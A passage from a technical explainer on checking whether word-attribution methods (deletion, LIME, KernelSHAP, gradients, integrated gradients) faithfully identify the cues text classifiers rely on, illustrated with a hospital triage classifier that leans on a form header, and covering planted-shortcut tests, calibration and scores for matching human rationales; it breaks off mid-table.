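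A neural classifier represents each word as a list of numbers, called its embedding. Gradient methods measure how fast the output would change if each of those numbers changed slightly. This gives several rates per word, which the developer has to reduce to a single score. The usual choices are the mean of the rates, their L2 norm (the square root of the sum of their squares), or their dot product with the embedding, known as "gradient times input".

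Integrated gradients takes the gradient at m points on a straight line from an uninformative baseline b, such as all zeros, to the real embeddings x:

score of word i = (x_i − b_i) · (1/m) Σ gradient_i at b + (k/m)(x − b), for k = 1 to m

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results.

| Method | Access needed | Runs for M words | Runs for the 20-word triage note |
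|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Probabilities | M + 1 | 21 |
| LIME | Probabilities | Set by the user | Often 1,000 |
| Exact Shapley values | Probabilities | 2^M | 1,048,576 |
| KernelSHAP | Probabilities | Set by the user | Often 512 |
| Gradient | Model weights | 1, plus a backward pass | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | Model weights | m, each with a backward pass | 100 to 1,000 |

The time an explanation takes depends on the classifier as well as the method. Delaunay timed a 512-copy explanation at 1.3 to 3.2 seconds on the faster decision models, but at 4 to 41 minutes on a general language model that writes out its answer each time. Explaining 10,000 notes would take about a working day on the faster models and at least four weeks on the general one. Even with 512 copies, the results are somewhat noisy. On ten texts, word rankings from 512 copies had correlations of 0.78 to 0.86 with rankings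 from 1,024 copies, compared with 0.60 to 0.67 for rankings from 128 copies.

### When either of two words is enough

Suppose the triage classifier's prediction depends only on the words "Rapid" and "assessment". It gives "immediate" a probability of 0.97 if the note contains one or both of them, and 0.05 if it contains neither.

| Words left in the note | Probability of "immediate" |
|---|---|
| "Rapid" and "assessment" | 0.97 |
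| "Rapid" only | 0.97 |
| "assessment" only | 0.97 |
| Neither | 0.05 |

Deleting either "Rapid" or "assessment" alone changes nothing, because the other word is still there. Both words therefore score zero, although together they determine the answer. The mistake is worse in a real classifier, where the other words would have small effects. If deleting "clammy" lowers the probability by 0.01 and no other deletion changes it, "clammy" receives the whole attribution. Alignment with the nurse's evidence then looks perfect, and the check passes a note it should have flagged.

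Shapley values avoid this. "Rapid" comes before "assessment" in half of all orders and raises the probability by 0.92. In the other half it comes later and adds nothing, so its average is 0.46. "Assessment" has the same average. LIME also gives each word 0.46 if half the copies lack the other word. But giving more weight to nearly complete copies lowers both scores, because those copies usually contain the other word.

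To see what the gradient methods do, let z₁ and z₂ slide between 0 (word absent) and 1 (word present), and write the rule as

p = 0.05 + 0.92 × [1 − (1 − z₁)(1 − z₂)]

The gradient for "Rapid" is 0.92 × (1 − z₂), which is zero when "assessment" is fully present. The plain gradient therefore misses both words, just as deletion does. Integrated gradients averages this gradient as both words go from 0 to 1, which gives 0.46.

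Delaunay tested this on real decision models, prompting each one to label a routine note "immediate" if it contained certain code words, such as "velvet" or "cobalt". For the cases in which a model followed this instruction, the table shows what share of the code words the method ranked at the top.

| Rule in the prompt | Deletion | LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One code word | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
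| Either of two | 0.714 | 0.893 | 1.000 |
| Any of three | 0.643 | 0.571 | 1.000 |
| Both of two | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 |

Deletion found some of the redundant words because removing one still changed the probability slightly, and even a tiny drop can raise a word's rank. The three-word results come from only 12 notes. A random ranking found 40.5% of the code words in those notes, so LIME's 57.1% is only modestly better than chance.

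KernelSHAP's perfect scores still leave something out. If the classifier needed both "Rapid" and "assessment", each word would again have a Shapley value of 0.46, the same as when either one is enough. An interaction score separates the two rules:

interaction = p(both) − p(first only) − p(second only) + p(neither)

It is −0.92 when either word alone is enough and +0.92 when the classifier needs both. The difference matters to the hospital because deleting "Rapid" from its form would break the shortcut only if the classifier needs both words.

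### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

With real data, nobody has a list of the words the classifier used. Researchers therefore test an attribution by removing the words it ranks highest. The two standard measures come from DeYoung and colleagues' ERASER benchmark. If R is the set of top-scored words, then

comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without R)

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(R alone)

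High comprehensiveness means the classifier needed the words in R. Low sufficiency, despite the name, means those words were enough by themselves, so a lower score is better. Testers often compute each measure for several sizes of R and average the results. Delaunay used the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words.

The invented header shows why a team needs both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. If R contains only "Rapid", sufficiency is 0.97 − 0.97 = 0, which is ideal, but comprehensiveness is also 0, as bad as it would be if R contained "aspirin" instead. If R contains both header words, sufficiency is still 0 and comprehensiveness rises to 0.92.

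Delaunay applied the measures to the smallest model, Tev1-0.8B. For its three-way answers on e-SNLI, comprehensiveness was 0.591 for deletion, 0.663 for LIME and 0.658 for KernelSHAP, against 0.195 for a random ranking. Deletion scored lowest of the three methods, but its top words agreed best with the words people had highlighted (59.1%, against 57.5% for LIME and 56.5% for KernelSHAP). The differences in agreement are small, but a team that chose the method that best matched people's highlights would have chosen the least faithful of the three by this measure.

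Both measures are flawed because they run the classifier on texts that nobody would write. Without the nurse's five words, the triage note contains the fragment "unwell since breakfast. Takes aspirin daily", and with only those words it reads "Pale clammy blood pressure 80/50". A classifier trained on whole notes may respond erratically to either. Comprehensiveness comes out too high if the classifier's probability falls because the text is garbled. If the classifier stays confident on a meaningless fragment, comprehensiveness comes out too low and sufficiency looks better than it should.

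In Delaunay's results, the comprehensiveness of the random ranking rose from 0.195 to 0.297 when the removed words were replaced with a mask placeholder rather than deleted. The random words had not become more important, so the placeholder must have disturbed the model. KernelSHAP's comprehensiveness fell from 0.658 to 0.584, so its lead over the random ranking shrank from 0.463 to 0.287.

On the triage notes, sufficiency was sometimes negative, meaning the model was more confident with a few words than with the whole note. Delaunay attributes this to neutral sentences diluting the model's confidence. That is plausible, but the model may also be reacting oddly to a bare list of symptoms.

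One way around the problem is to retrain the classifier on texts without the top-ranked words, so that such texts resemble its training data. But the retrained classifier may learn a different cue, and the team wanted to know which words the original relied on. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) proposes testing with counterfactuals, altered texts that change the model's answer, though its protocol has covered only classification tasks.

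### Planting a shortcut to test the methods

In 2021, Bastings and colleagues published a protocol for planting a shortcut in the training data, so that the correct answer is known, and then testing whether attribution methods find it. Their later summary illustrates the protocol with two nonsense words, "zeroa" and "onea", and film reviews labelled 0 for negative or 1 for positive.

1. The testers choose a rule. If "zeroa" comes before "onea", the label is 0, and if "onea" comes first, it is 1.
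2. They copy some real reviews, insert both words at random positions and set the label by the rule. "A charming and zeroa fun onea movie" gets the label 0, although it is praise. These extra examples make the dataset 20% larger.
3. They insert just one of the words into some other reviews and leave the labels alone, so that neither word predicts anything by itself.
4. They train one model on the mixed data and another on the original data.
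5. They test both on reviews that all contain the shortcut. The first model should be right nearly every time, and the second should do no better than chance.

The last step is to verify that the model learned the rule and that nothing else in those reviews predicts the label. Bastings and colleagues ran the protocol on SST-2, on longer film reviews from IMDB, and on toxic comments, using BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network. The shortcuts they planted were a single word, a word that counts only when another is present, and a pair of words in a fixed order. Models trained on the mixed data scored at least 99.7% on the planted test sets, compared with 50% for those trained on the original data. On ordinary test data, the planted shortcuts lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 points on average, so a normal held-out test would have revealed almost nothing.

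The testers ranked the attribution methods with two measures. Precision@k is the share of the k planted words that appear among the k highest-scored words. Mean rank is how far down the list a person must read to find all the planted words, so it helps identify methods that rank one word of a pair high and the other low. On toxic comments with an ordered pair, two ways of reducing an LSTM's gradient to word scores had similar precision, 0.56 and 0.60, but mean ranks of 13 and 21.

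The table gives precision for BERT. "Logit" is the usual name for the raw score behind a probability.

| Method and settings | SST-2, one word | SST-2, ordered pair | Toxic comments, one word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Gradient of logit, mean | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| Integrated gradients, mask baseline, logit | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
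| Integrated gradients, mask baseline, probability | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| Integrated gradients, padding baseline, logit | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| LIME, 100 copies | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 0.98 | 0.77 | 1.00 |

The settings matter as much as the choice of method. A developer who takes the L2 norm of a gradient finds almost every planted word, but one who takes the mean of the same gradient finds fewer than half. Bastings and colleagues blame the mean for another group's result, in which gradient methods found a planted word in SST-2 only 12–13% of the time. Integrated gradients falls from 0.71 to 0.14 on the ordered pair when the baseline changes from a mask to padding, the filler that brings short texts up to a standard length. This also weakens the study by Bihani and Rayz, which relied on integrated gradients, because some of the words it picked out may have had little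 to do with the models' answers.

The L2 norm, the best method for BERT, did poorly on the LSTM, with a precision of only about 0.5 on the two-word shortcuts. Gradient times input had a precision of 1.00 on the LSTM's single-word shortcuts but only 0.35 on one of the two-word shortcuts, so success with one planted word is weak evidence that a method will find a two-word shortcut.

The protocol has limits. Each result comes from a single training run. The planted words predict the label perfectly, whereas a real cue such as the triage header predicts it only most of the time. The L2 norm is never negative, so it doesn't show whether a word supported the label or counted against it.

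Later work has taken up the idea without settling which method is best. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of such methods, describes the protocol as valuable because it supplies a known answer about the model, which human rationales can't. Delaunay's code-word test is related but isn't a replication, because the models were given the rule in the prompt and hadn't learned it from training data. That test also left out gradient methods, and the 2021 test left out Shapley values, so together they can't show whether KernelSHAP or the L2 norm would do better on the same classifier.

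### Why high confidence makes attribution harder

The two-signal check examines only confident predictions, which are the hardest to explain because the same evidence changes their probability less. A two-label classifier adds up evidence as log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and converts the total into a probability, p. A small change in log-odds changes p by about p(1 − p) times as much. That factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.029 at p = 0.97, which is nearly nine times smaller.

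Delaunay gives the example of a triage note with two danger signs. Removing one lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, a large loss of evidence, but the probability falls only from 0.989 to 0.943, which makes the sign look as if it hardly mattered.

This saturation can also change the relative size of the scores. Suppose the log-odds of "immediate" are −1.5 for an empty note, the header adds 3.5, and the rest of the note adds 1.5. The total is 3.5, which is a probability of 0.97. Treating the header as one unit and the rest as another gives these shares:

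| Calculation | Header | Rest of the note |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion or Shapley values on log-odds | 70% | 30% |
| Shapley values on probabilities | 74% | 26% |
| Deletion on probabilities | 84% | 16% |
| Deletion on probabilities, after temperature scaling with T = 2 | 74% | 26% |

Deleting the header lowers the probability to 0.50, out of the region where the probability curve is flat, while deleting everything else lowers it only to 0.88. Measuring deletions by the change in probability therefore understates the smaller contribution. The last row matters for a team that has recalibrated its classifier, because the temperature changes the attribution, and therefore the alignment score, without changing how the classifier uses the words. On log-odds, a single temperature would divide both contributions by the same number and leave the shares at 70% and 30%.

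Computing KernelSHAP on log-odds needs no extra runs, because the tester just transforms the probabilities already collected. Delaunay compared the two scales and found that the advantage depends on the question. Both found every code word in the "either of two" and "any of three" rules, so the log-odds scale did not improve the ranking. It helped in recovering the rule itself from interaction scores:

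| Rule in the prompt | Recovered using probabilities | Recovered using log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two | 82.1% | 100% |
| Any of three | 57.1% | 89.3% |
| Both of two | 100% | 92.0% |

The last rule reverses the result because the probability stays near zero until both words are present. Log-odds magnify tiny differences near zero, such as the one between 0.001 and 0.002.

On ordinary texts, the log-odds version had significantly better comprehensiveness when Delaunay measured it in log-odds, but not when he measured it in probabilities. Part of that gain probably comes from scoring the method on the scale it was fitted to. The scale also affects the ranking for integrated gradients. Switching from logits to probabilities cut its precision on toxic comments from 0.69 to 0.28 in the planted-shortcut test on BERT with a mask baseline.

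### Calibration on texts with missing words

LIME and KernelSHAP build their scores from the classifier's probabilities on damaged texts. Good calibration on complete texts does not guarantee that those probabilities mean anything. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, studied what happens when they don't. They define the predictive power of a set of features as the amount by which seeing those features reduces the model's average loss, compared with seeing none. They prove that

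predictive power = baseline bias + information about the label − calibration error

The baseline bias measures how far the model's output on an empty input is from the true label frequencies. The information term measures how much the model's output reveals about the correct label when the input contains only the selected words. The last term is the calibration error on the same partial inputs. A group of words can therefore look unimportant because the model's probabilities are poorly calibrated on those words alone, even if the words carry plenty of information.

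Decker and colleagues also derive a limit on how far miscalibration can distort the explanation of a single prediction:

mean squared distortion ≤ 2 × (largest calibration error) + √(8 ln(1/δ))

The limit holds with probability 1 − δ. At 95%, the square root alone is about 4.9, but the mean squared distortion of Shapley values computed on probabilities can't exceed 4, because those values lie between −1 and 1. The limit is therefore uninformative at that level, and the case for single explanations has to rest on the experiments.

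Those experiments used tabular data and images. Ordinary temperature scaling, fitted on complete inputs, often worsened calibration on partial inputs. It raised a vision transformer's largest calibration error from 0.262 to 0.306, though this measure isn't comparable with the ECE figures given earlier. The proposed remedy, ReCalX, sorts partial inputs into ten groups by the share of features removed and fits a separate temperature for each group. Using 200 validation examples, with ten partial copies of each per group, it reduced the transformer's largest error to 0.008.

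The explanations also improved. They changed less when the researchers altered an image slightly. On a table of electricity data, removing the three features that ReCalX ranked highest and retraining the model raised its loss by 33%, compared with 24% for the top three in the original ranking.

*Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025), an earlier version of the work, adds that the recalibrated explanations agreed better with the parts of an image that people consider important. This is an improvement if the model really uses the object, but a faithful explanation of the horse classifier that relied on a source tag should have highlighted the tag instead of the horse.

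None of these tests involved text. Deleting half the words of a 20-word note may do more damage, or a different kind, than blanking out half an image. A team can measure the effect on its own classifier by computing calibration error for notes with 10%, 50% and 90% of the words removed.

### Words with low scores can still matter

In *Mitigating the Inconsistency Between Word Saliency and Model Confidence*, Zhan, Wu and colleagues (2022) scored words by the gradient, then removed either the highest-scored or the lowest-scored 10%. They found that removing low-scored words can affect the model's confidence almost as much as removing high-scored ones.

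| Model and dataset | Fall in confidence without the top 10% | Fall in confidence without the bottom 10% |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, AG News | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| LSTM, film reviews (MR) | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| BERT, AG News | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| BERT, film reviews (MR) | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Zhan and colleagues call the last column "sufficiency", but the usual measure of that name keeps only the top words. They also counted how many words they had to remove before the label changed. For BERT on AG News, the average was 34.0 words when they removed the most important words first, and 35.6 when they removed the least important first.

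They attribute this to the models representing a text in nearly the same way after its important words are removed. Other explanations also fit. BERT's average confidence on AG News was 0.98, so saturation would hide most small effects. A football story contains many words that would each identify it as sport, so removing a few still leaves others that do. The gradient scores may also have been poor, since the planted-shortcut results depended heavily on the settings.

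Whatever the cause, a low score for "Rapid" doesn't show that the model ignored the header. A team that already suspects a group of words should delete the whole group at once. In the example where either word was enough, deleting both lowers the probability by 0.92, although each scored zero on its own.

Zhan and colleagues also propose a training method that teaches a model to distinguish texts missing their important words from texts missing their unimportant ones. For BERT on AG News, it increased the two drops in confidence to 0.08 and 0.04, while accuracy fell from 95.2% to 94.9%. The method may suit a team building a new classifier, but it can't explain one already in use, because retraining produces a different model.

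### Choosing and validating a method

A team can settle on a method before it looks at any flags, using these steps.

1. **List what the access allows.** With probabilities only, KernelSHAP is the best starting point, and deletion is a cheap comparison. With the model's weights, the team should add the L2 norm of the gradient, and integrated gradients computed on logits. Attention weights, which a transformer uses internally to combine words, are a weaker candidate. Firmawan and Darnoto (2026), in *Cross-Domain Faithfulness Evaluation of SHAP and Attention-Based Explanations in Transformer NLP Models*, found SHAP more faithful than attention in all four models they tested, on both film reviews and hate speech.

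2. **Plant shortcuts like the ones it fears.** The hospital could insert invented form titles into a copy of its training notes. One title should work through a single word, one through either of two words, and one only through both together. It then trains a copy of the classifier and verifies the shortcuts as Bastings and colleagues did. If it can't retrain the model, it can put the rule in the prompt, but that is weaker evidence about shortcuts learned in training.

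3. **Compare settings as well as methods.** For each combination of baseline, number of copies and scale, the team records precision@k and mean rank over several training runs, next to a random ranking. It then fixes the winning settings. If it could still change them after seeing real predictions, it could keep adjusting until the flags looked right.

4. **Test the real classifier on confident predictions.** The team measures comprehensiveness and sufficiency on notes above its confidence threshold, once with gaps and once with a placeholder. The chosen method should beat a random ranking both ways.

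5. **Check that the ranking is stable.** The team doubles the number of copies for a sample of notes. If the top words change, the original number was too small.

6. **Keep human rationales out of the choice.** A method chosen because it agrees with the nurse will tend to make every classifier look well aligned, including one that reads only the header.

7. **Repeat the tests when the texts change.** Firmawan and Darnoto found that SHAP and attention agreed less when they moved between film reviews and hate speech, so a result from one kind of text may not carry over to another.

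The team can also use the precision from step 3 to estimate roughly how far to trust a flag. If the method found 80% of the planted words, the team has little reason to be more than 80% sure it has found the right words in a real note, where the cue is probably less clear-cut.

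## Scoring the match with accepted evidence

Once a team trusts its attributions, it needs something to compare them with. For the triage note, that has so far been the five words one nurse marked. A hospital with thousands of notes needs many more marked notes, or a substitute that takes less work to produce, and a formula that turns the comparison into a number. The choice of evidence and the choice of formula can each change which notes the check flags.

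### Sources of reference evidence

| Source | Cost | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Marked rationales | Somebody has to read every text | Annotators leave out valid evidence and disagree with each other |
| Expert term list | A few experts' time, once | A word counts as evidence whatever its context |
| Similarity between word and label | Computing time | Opposites look similar, and related words look unrelated |
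| Training-data statistic | Computing time | The list can include the shortcut |

DeYoung and colleagues cite earlier research finding that, for some tasks, people who are already labelling a text need little extra effort to mark their rationales. A team that has only labels must pay annotators to read the texts again. The instructions given to annotators also affect the match score. In e-SNLI, annotators who judged a pair of sentences "neutral" could highlight words only in the second sentence, so a classifier that also used the first would score lower even if its reasoning was sound.

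A language model can draft the rationales instead. *Learning to Explain* (2026) took this approach and had two people verify samples of the drafts. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), was 0.84 for film reviews and 0.64 for judgements of grammar. Alpha was 0.46 for HateXplain, a collection of social media posts, each annotated by three people. The gap is partly due to how subjective hate speech is, but people probably also agree more when they check a draft than when they annotate a text from scratch.

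A list of what matters in a task saves experts reading time because it can be applied to new cases without further work from them. *T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of written explanations, used ten experts in medicine, cosmology and psychology to develop such lists for seven tasks. An AI research tool drafted each list from the literature, and the experts then deleted, added and revised items until they agreed. By contrast, an earlier study cited in *T-FIX* used seven physicians to annotate just 18 explanations of sepsis diagnoses.

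A team loses much of this knowledge by reducing it to a list of words. One sepsis criterion is an age over 65, but a list that accepts any age can't distinguish 72 from 37. Another requires at least two symptoms from a set, so no single word meets it.

In moderation, a classifier can match a list of accepted evidence and still follow a bad rule. *HateXScore* (Hu and Lee, 2026) checks a model's written explanation for protected groups, using a United Nations list that users can replace with a platform's own policy. It also requires the explanation to connect the group with the hateful content. Without that requirement, a classifier that called every post about a religious group hateful would look well aligned, because it would be relying on listed words.

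A program can select accepted evidence without experts by comparing each word's embedding with that of the label's name and keeping the closest words. *Automated Trustworthiness Oracle Generation for Machine Learning Text Classifiers* (Nguyen Tung, Cho and colleagues, 2024) bases its TOKI method on this idea and describes several of its weaknesses. Common embeddings place "expensive" close to "cheaper". "Extension" is related to "computer" only through "file". "Bank" is evidence for economics in some sentences but not others.

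The comparison would work particularly badly for the triage classifier, because its label is "immediate". "Rapid" is closer in meaning to "immediate" than "clammy" is, so the comparison could well accept the word from the header and reject the symptom. The hospital would do better to compare words with a phrase such as "medical emergency".

### When the statistic contains the shortcut

Any statistic that scores words by how well they predict the label in the training data will also give shortcuts high scores. Local mutual information, for example, ranked the header word "Rapid" well above "clammy". If the hospital accepted the highest-scoring words as evidence, its list would include the header. The classifier that gave the header 70% of its attribution would then look well aligned, and one that relied on rare but genuine symptoms might look suspicious.

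The classifier and the statistic come from the same notes, so agreement between them shows only that the classifier learned the patterns in those notes. In the news collection Verma audited, such a statistic would rank the news agency's name among the best evidence that an article is true.

Bihani and Rayz instead treated a high score as a reason for suspicion, but good and bad evidence can both score highly. Nguyen Tung and colleagues collect the words that a classifier relied on in its training data, which also include good and bad evidence, and use similarity to the label to separate the two.

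The hospital could instead compute the statistic on notes from another hospital with different forms. This would remove the header's effect, but not the effect of any misleading habit the two hospitals share.

### Four scores for one note

Suppose the 12 most important words in the triage note have the following shares of the attribution. The nurse's words are in bold.

> Rapid 30%, assessment 25%, form 15%, **clammy** 6%, unwell 5%, **80/50** 4%, aspirin 3%, **pale** 2.5%, 58 2%, **pressure** 1.5%, breakfast 1.2%, **blood** 1%

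The other eight words share the remaining 3.8%. If a neural classifier splits a word into fragments, the team should add up the fragments' scores before comparing, so that both sides of the comparison use whole words.

**Intersection over union**, or IoU, divides the number of words in both sets by the number in either. Call the nurse's words R and the classifier's four top-ranked words T. Only "clammy" is in both:

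IoU = |R ∩ T| / |R ∪ T| = 1 / (5 + 4 − 1) = 1/8

**Token F1** combines precision, the share of T that the nurse marked, with recall, the share of R that the classifier found. Here precision is 1/4 and recall is 1/5:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.25 × 0.20 / 0.45 = 0.22

For a single text, F1 always equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so the two scores rank any set of notes in the same order, but the same cut-off is stricter for IoU. DeYoung and colleagues count a match only when IoU exceeds 0.5, which corresponds to an F1 of 0.67, and the triage note fails this test on either score.

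Both scores depend on how many words the team takes from the top of the ranking. With eight words instead of four, three match the nurse's. IoU rises to 0.30 and F1 to 0.46, although the classifier hasn't changed. The team should therefore set the number in advance, for instance at the average length of a human rationale.

The **area under the precision-recall curve**, or AUPRC, avoids that choice by using the whole ranking. A common way to calculate it is to go down the list, work out the precision at each of the nurse's words, and take the average. Her words are in positions 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12:

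AUPRC = (1/4 + 2/6 + 3/8 + 4/10 + 5/12) / 5 = 0.355

The **share of attribution on the rationale** uses the size of the scores as well as their order. For this note, it is 6 + 4 + 2.5 + 1.5 + 1 = 15%. If an attribution method also gives negative scores, the team can calculate the share from only the words that supported the label. Otherwise, positive and negative scores could cancel, and the share could exceed 100%.

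### Correcting for chance

An AUPRC of 0.355 is little evidence that the classifier found the right words, because ranking the 20 words at random would give an average AUPRC of 0.353. The classifier's top four words include one of the nurse's five, which is also the average for four words chosen at random (4 × 5 / 20 = 1).

The chance level varies greatly between tasks. These AUPRC figures come from DeYoung and colleagues:

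| Task | Random scores | Attention | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense questions (CoS-E) | 0.594 | 0.606 | 0.544 |
| e-SNLI | 0.357 | 0.395 | 0.513 |
| Full-length medical articles (Evidence Inference) | 0.014 | 0.506 | 0.014 |

An AUPRC of about 0.5 is worse than random on the short questions and far above random on the long articles.

For the share of attribution, the correction needs only the rationale's coverage, meaning the fraction of the text's words that it contains:

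corrected score = (share − coverage) / (1 − coverage)

A score of 0 means the rationale received no more attribution than expected from its length, and a score of 1 means it received all the attribution. The nurse's five words make up 25% of the note.

| Share of attribution on the nurse's words | Corrected score |
|---|---|
| 15%, the header classifier | −0.13 |
| 25% | 0 |
| 30% | 0.07 |
| 70%, a classifier that relies on the clinical signs | 0.60 |

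In the third row, a share of 30% could pass for moderate alignment, but the corrected score is only (0.30 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) ≈ 0.07. The formula isn't useful for a label such as "can wait", which may have no evidence words.

Subtracting the chance score also works for F1. If a set of four words and a set of five share one word, F1 is 0.22. The F1 expected by chance is also 0.22, so the corrected F1 is zero.

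These corrections assume that every word is equally likely to attract attribution. If a method gives almost no attribution to "in", "by" and "since", the nurse's words make up five of the remaining 17, or 29%, and a 30% share of attribution gets a corrected score of only about 0.01. But a team can't assume that function words always score near zero. In *EXSUM*, Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022) found that over a third of very common words such as "for" had SHAP scores outside −0.05 to 0.05 in a sentiment classifier based on RoBERTa. A good classifier may therefore fall well short of a corrected score of 1, so the team needs to know what scores are normal for its own classifier.

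### Averaging scores to compare models

One explanation is a poor guide to a model's general behaviour. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the word "memorable" had a SHAP score of 0.48 in a positive review, but only 3.1% of words at least as positive contributed that much. To cover 90% of such words, the range of SHAP scores had to run from −0.01 to 1, which includes words that contribute nothing.

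Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan, in *Explanation Alignment*, a project at MIT, therefore average the scores over a whole dataset:

explanation alignment = (A₁ + A₂ + … + A_N) / N

A is the alignment score for one item and N is the number of items. The paper uses two alignment scores, intersection over union (IoU) and the Pointing Game. The Pointing Game score is 1 if the most important pixel lies inside the region people consider relevant, and 0 otherwise. The triage note would score 0 on the Pointing Game because its top word is "Rapid". All the paper's experiments use images.

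The first experiment used pictures of handwritten digits with a small coloured square added. The colour always indicated the digit in one model's training data and was random in the other's.

| Model | Accuracy, colour matches digit | Accuracy, random colours | Top pixel in digit | Top pixel in square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on random colours | 98.1% | 98.1% | 69.9% | 0% |
| Trained on matching colours | 99.6% | 46.1% | 4.8% | 93.7% |

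The wrong model has higher accuracy on the matching pictures, but the alignment scores clearly separate the two models without using any pictures with random colours. Once the researchers suspected the square, they could also treat it as the reference region and measure how much the model relied on it, as a hospital could do with its header.

The second experiment trained models to recognise smiles in photographs. In one training set, smiling almost always appeared with black hair. The model trained on it reached 93.6% accuracy on similarly biased test pictures, but its top pixel was never in the mouth region. A model trained on balanced data had its top pixel there in 26.3% of pictures. Bang and colleagues point out that cheeks and eyes also show whether someone is smiling. Without the biased model for comparison, 26.3% might look like evidence of a shortcut.

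They then trained three copies on the balanced data. All reached 92–93% accuracy, but they used different parts of the face:

| Model | Top pixel on mouth | Top pixel on nose | Top pixel on skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84.0% | 2.0% | 99.4% |
| B | 0.2% | 54.3% | 100.0% |
| C | 39.0% | 29.8% | 99.9% |

A team that accepted only the mouth as evidence would probably flag model B for using a shortcut. If the team accepted any skin, all three models would pass, largely because skin covers so much of the picture. Correcting for the region's size would make the skin scores much less impressive.

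Finally, the researchers compared 195 models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Average IoU ranged from 0 to 0.2 with one attribution method and from 0.1 to 0.6 with another, so a comparison is fair only if it uses the same method for every model. Even then, models that process images in patches scored lower partly because the method produced blocky explanations for them. IoU and the Pointing Game ranked the models in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.90.

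Better alignment did not predict how well a model's features carried over to a second image collection, CIFAR-100. Bang and colleagues suggest that those small, simple images may not require good alignment. Still, the result is evidence against using an average score to predict performance on new data. The paper's strongest evidence comes from models that learned a cue the researchers already knew about.

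An average over all notes can also hide a failure on some of them. Of the hospital's 1,000 held-out notes, 206 carry the header. If corrected alignment were 0 on those and 0.6 on the rest, the average would be 0.48, and a reader would have little reason to suspect that the classifier ignores the evidence on a fifth of the notes. The hospital should report separate averages for each form and each predicted label.

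### When annotators mark different words

When several people mark the same text, the team has to merge their choices into a single reference set of words. The union keeps every word that anyone marked, and the intersection keeps only the words that everyone marked. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) uses a common compromise, which keeps a word if at least half the annotators marked it. With three annotators, a word needs two votes, but with two annotators it needs only one, so the result is the same as the union.

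*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) compares the union and the intersection on HateXplain and concludes that including the disputed words helps models detect hate speech. It also warns that if a text has only one annotator, the reference depends on how many words that person tends to mark.

*Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens if researchers keep annotators' disagreement instead of resolving it by vote. The study used HateXplain, with 20,000 posts and three annotators per post, and HateBRXplain, with 7,000 Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians and two expert annotators. Agreement on the rationales, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.49 for HateXplain and 0.62 for HateBRXplain.

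They trained BERT models in two ways that use human rationales, and varied how they represented those rationales. A hard rationale gives each word a 0 or 1 by majority vote. A soft rationale gives each word a value between 0 and 1, so a word that two of three people marked can count for more than a word that one person marked. They also tried using the union of the marked words, random words, and the whole text as rationales.

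Their metrics similarly divide into hard and soft. IoU and token F1 are hard because they are calculated from a definite set of words, while AUPRC is soft because it uses the ranking. They also used soft versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which weaken each word's embedding in proportion to its score instead of deleting the word.

The table gives the results for one of the two training methods, SRA, which trains a model's attention to match the human rationales. The last row gives the results for a loss that treats attention and rationale as distributions and penalises the difference between them.

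| Rationales used in training | HateXplain: IoU, F1, AUPRC | HateBRXplain: IoU, F1, AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.539, 0.651, 0.753 | 0.716, 0.745, 0.831 |
| Soft, standard soft loss | 0.372, 0.474, 0.725 | 0.105, 0.322, 0.663 |
| Soft, distribution loss | 0.530, 0.681, 0.798 | 0.429, 0.655, 0.814 |

Muscato and colleagues conclude that softer rationales score better on both hard and soft metrics. The table supports this only for HateXplain, and only with the right loss. On the Brazilian comments, where annotators agreed more, hard rationales did best on all three scores. The study used a single random seed, so some of the smaller differences may be noise.

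The choice of metric also mattered. Across the HateXplain models, IoU and AUPRC had a correlation of 0.01, compared with 0.90 for the two image scores in the MIT work. The HateXplain estimate is rough because it comes from only about ten models, but a team working with text shouldn't assume that one alignment score can replace another.

These scores are weak evidence of faithfulness, because training pushed the models' attention towards the human rationales. The more useful result for the two-signal check is how much the people differed. The average IoU between annotators was 0.35 on one dataset and 0.67 on the other. (The study prints the same dataset name for both, but the lower figure evidently belongs to HateXplain.)

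In the study, five people of different backgrounds also judged a model's highlighted words on 40 HateXplain posts. The sample mixed right and wrong labels with right and wrong rationales. The judges rated plausibility, faithfulness and clarity from 1 to 5, and agreement was low. The five plausibility ratings were 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1 for a sarcastic post about girls joining the Boy Scouts, and 4, 4, 4, 4 and 3 for a post with openly abusive words. The faithfulness ratings deserve less weight, because the judges saw only the highlights and had to guess how removing those words would affect the model's output.

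### Why one cut-off does not fit every text

In one HateXplain post attacking supporters of immigration, the three annotators marked six, eight and five words as evidence. The IoU between the second and third annotators' selections is 4/9, or 0.44, so they would not count as a match under a cut-off of 0.5.

The model trained on soft rationales highlighted nine words, exactly the union of what the three people had marked. Its score depends on how the team merges their choices:

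| Reference | Words | IoU with the model's nine words |
|---|---|---|
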